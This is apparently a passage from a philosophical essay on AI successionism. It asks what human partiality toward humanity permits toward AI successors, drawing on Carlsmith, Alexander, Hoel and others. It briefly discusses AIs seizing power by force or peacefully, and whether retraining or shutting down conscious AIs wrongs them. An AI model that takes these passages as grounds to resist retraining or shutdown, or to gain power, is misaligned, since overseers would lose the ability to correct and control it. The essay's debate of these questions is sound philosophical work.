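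In a 2026 Vox essay, the source of the line "we're valuable to us", Sigal Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, never value from a cosmic vantage point. If she is right, successionists who claim that AIs would be more valuable than people have to say to whom. But the AIs could be valuable to themselves, so her principle supports ranking humans above them only from a human point of view.

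That is enough for Samuel's purpose, to persuade human readers to develop a new humanism before the successionists win. She doesn't want to keep people as they are. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes a duty "to remain profoundly human", and Samuel takes this sort of response to mean that we may use technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She finds it insufficient because humans have always changed, and even farming reshaped our jaws. She asks instead what we want our species to become, a question humans would have to answer from their own standpoint.

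The writer Erik Hoel aims for a stronger conclusion in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He thinks whether we should give the future moral worth depends on whether we can recognise it as human, and he calls this an "axiomatic moral principle in its own right". Such a principle would have to apply to the alien observer too, but Hoel says we must find the future recognisable, and she might recognise the successors' world more easily than ours. In a passage that a reader quotes below Panickssery's post, he says anything other than humans will be immoral "except by its own incommensurate and alien standards". That exception lets the successors judge their world by their own standards, so Hoel needs a further argument for preferring ours.

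*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues for none of the three conclusions, though it may seem to defend humanity. Alexander first asks whether AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy. Even if all of this went well, he would still feel some resistance. To explain why, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and probably conscious, but he thinks that even Larry Page would want us to stop them. He doubts that wanting this makes us speciesist, just as it wouldn't have been racist of Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out.

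Alexander explains that the fleet does wrong because the rights to life, liberty and property trump worries about which species is superior. The alien observer could agree, since nobody has to be human to see this. But Alexander's argument is about killing and theft. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force, and in his optimistic story, humans may die out because robots make more enjoyable partners. If he thought that outcome was a catastrophe, he would need an argument about the loss of humanity, and he doesn't offer one.

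Carlsmith's discussion of Aristotle belongs to *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays mostly about how beings with different values should treat one another. In the series he defends what he calls humanism, meaning something like people standing together in an uncaring universe and taking responsibility for what they do. He worries, though, that the word is "too close to species-ism", and says that non-humans could be humanists too. Successors who shared this outlook would keep most of what he defends. His humanism therefore doesn't depend on any of the three conclusions, and it gives opponents of replacement little support unless the successors are quite unlike us.

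Carlsmith also describes a difficulty for anyone who judges the future only by her own values. Many human values are partial in ways that divide people, as when Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally for Sally. Someone who trusts only those who share her exact values may end up distrusting every other human, and even herself a year from now. A defender who says replacement is worse from "our" standpoint is relying on something people share despite these differences. A wish for the species to continue may be one of the few candidates.

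### What a partial ranking permits

Preferring an outcome doesn't show what someone may do to bring it about. McMahan's limit on partiality applies here too. A mother may rescue her own son from a river before other children, but she may not drown another child to save him.

**Declining to create successors** is the easiest choice to defend. A couple who decide against having a third child don't injure that child. Carlsmith makes a similar point about choosing which kind of being to create. If you divert a boulder from a button that will create Sally to one that will create Bill, you haven't brainwashed Sally. He adds that training today's AIs is less like creating a mind from scratch, and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. So if a system became conscious during training, people who then retrained it to suit their own plans would be altering an existing mind, and could no longer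 say they were only declining to create one.

Whether people may **limit the successors' numbers** depends on when they do it. Before any successors exist, deciding to create a thousand rather than a million is like the couple's decision. Once successors exist and want young of their own, a limit restricts beings who have plans and may suffer if they can't carry them out. There could still be good reasons for a limit, since a thousand machines that copied themselves every month would number more than eight billion in under two years. But a rule that protected everyone from overcrowding would have an impartial justification, and would have to apply to human families too if they grew as fast. Attachment to humanity couldn't justify keeping the successors childless just so that humans would always outnumber them.

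**Refusing to hand over resources** is harder to judge because it depends on who owns them and how badly the successors need them. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for the neighbours' children's, but he may not take those children's lunch money to pay for hers. Similarly, people could keep land and energy for human use if the successors already had enough to live well. But it would be monstrous to keep energy for heated swimming pools if the successors would shut down for good without it.

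Loving one's family doesn't give anyone a claim to resources that nobody owns yet. In the comments on Panickssery's post, a reader proposes dividing the universe between Mundane Mandy, who wants friends and family living good lives in biological bodies, and Galaxy-brain Gavin, who values every kind of mind impartially. Mandy gets everything within a billion light years and Gavin gets the rest. Another reader thinks we could only ever reach about ten billion light years. In that case, Mandy would have roughly a thousandth of the reachable volume, which is still far more than humanity needs.

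It would also be spiteful for the last humans to destroy everything so that the successors inherited nothing. A farmer may leave his land to his daughter rather than to a stranger, but if he has no daughter, burning the barns to keep them from a stranger doesn't favour anyone.

Partiality toward humanity doesn't justify **harming successors who already exist**. Even if replacement is a catastrophe relative to us, we may not switch off peaceful successors to prevent it. Similarly, a mother whose son will die without a new heart may not kill another child to save him, even if his death would be the worst thing that could happen from her standpoint. A defender of humanity might answer that people sometimes accept terrible measures to avert a catastrophe, as when engineers flood a farm to save a city. But the farmer can see that the drowning of a city would be terrible from his own standpoint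 too, whereas the successors needn't see the end of humanity that way.

Self-defence is an exception, but it doesn't depend on loyalty to humanity. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments from the fear that AIs will gain power peacefully and fill the future with things we don't value. In the first case, the AIs would be aggressors whom people may fight. To test the second fear, he imagines a growing sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. He thinks liberal societies would have no business stopping them, though such societies could intervene if someone tortured children in private. He also suggests that we should be the sort of beings that aliens wouldn't need to fear if they discovered they were about to create us.

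### Whether governments may act on the attachment

A father can favour his daughter with his own time and money, but a government spends everyone's money and can imprison people who disobey. Some citizens don't share the attachment to humanity. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, roughly three in ten people didn't think extinction would be bad.

Governments often preserve things that some taxpayers don't care about, such as cathedrals and minority languages, and this doesn't seem to wrong anyone much. They could likewise support human survival by, for example, making childcare cheaper for people who want children. Banning the creation of successors would burden some people more, particularly researchers who have built their careers around it. These researchers might ask for the same tolerance as Carlsmith's sect, but the sect's members use only their own gardens, while people who create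 a population to inherit the Earth are giving away something that also belongs to others. Similarly, a town may stop a resident from damming the river even if he sincerely believes a lake would be better.

A government would be less free to act on an attachment to humanity once successors lived in its territory and obeyed its laws. If it then favoured humans in its courts or hospitals, it would resemble a state that favours its largest ethnic group.

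Partiality toward humanity would permit the least in the purest case of peaceful replacement, where people gradually choose to have fewer children. Preventing the end of humanity would then require making people have children they didn't want, which would gravely injure them. Someone could think that these people's choices were leading to a catastrophe and still have no right to do more than argue with them.

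The same limit would protect people attached to humanity if they became the minority. One of Panickssery's readers thinks most people might eventually see creating an unenhanced human as child abuse, because the child could have a much worse life than an enhanced one. Giving each side its own planet wouldn't satisfy someone who believed this, since we don't tolerate child abuse just because it happens far away. But if the children's lives were good, an indifferent majority would have no more right to stop people from having them than an attached majority would have to force others to become parents.

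### Mistaken, or merely unattached

If replacement were worse from every standpoint, everyone who welcomed it would be making a mistake. We can't establish that by appealing to our attachment to humanity, so a man who doesn't mind the end of the species may just be uninterested, like someone who has never cared about his family tree. He is overlooking something only if being human gives each of us a reason to care about humanity, which nobody has yet shown.

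A man who feels no attachment to humanity may not mind its replacement, but he would be wrong to tell other people that they shouldn't mind either. Panickssery mainly objects that successionist philosophies deny her preference for humanity altogether and tell people to be happy about their replacement. A man who never wanted to marry can reasonably say that he doesn't miss having a wife, but he can't tell a widower to cheer up because there are kinder women. Someone attached to humanity would make the opposite mistake by accusing the unattached man of betraying a loyalty he never felt.

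Some people who feel no attachment to humanity may be more attached than they think. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts the spread of ideologies that relieve the pain of thinking about AI's dangers by presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. A researcher who couldn't sleep until he decided that his work was the next step in cosmic evolution might ask himself whether he had stopped caring about humanity or had only found a way to stop worrying. If he would care again after thinking it through calmly, then even on Williams's theory he has a reason to care now. But the explanation doesn't fit everyone. Moravec was looking forward to the children of our minds in 1988, when very few people were worried about AI.
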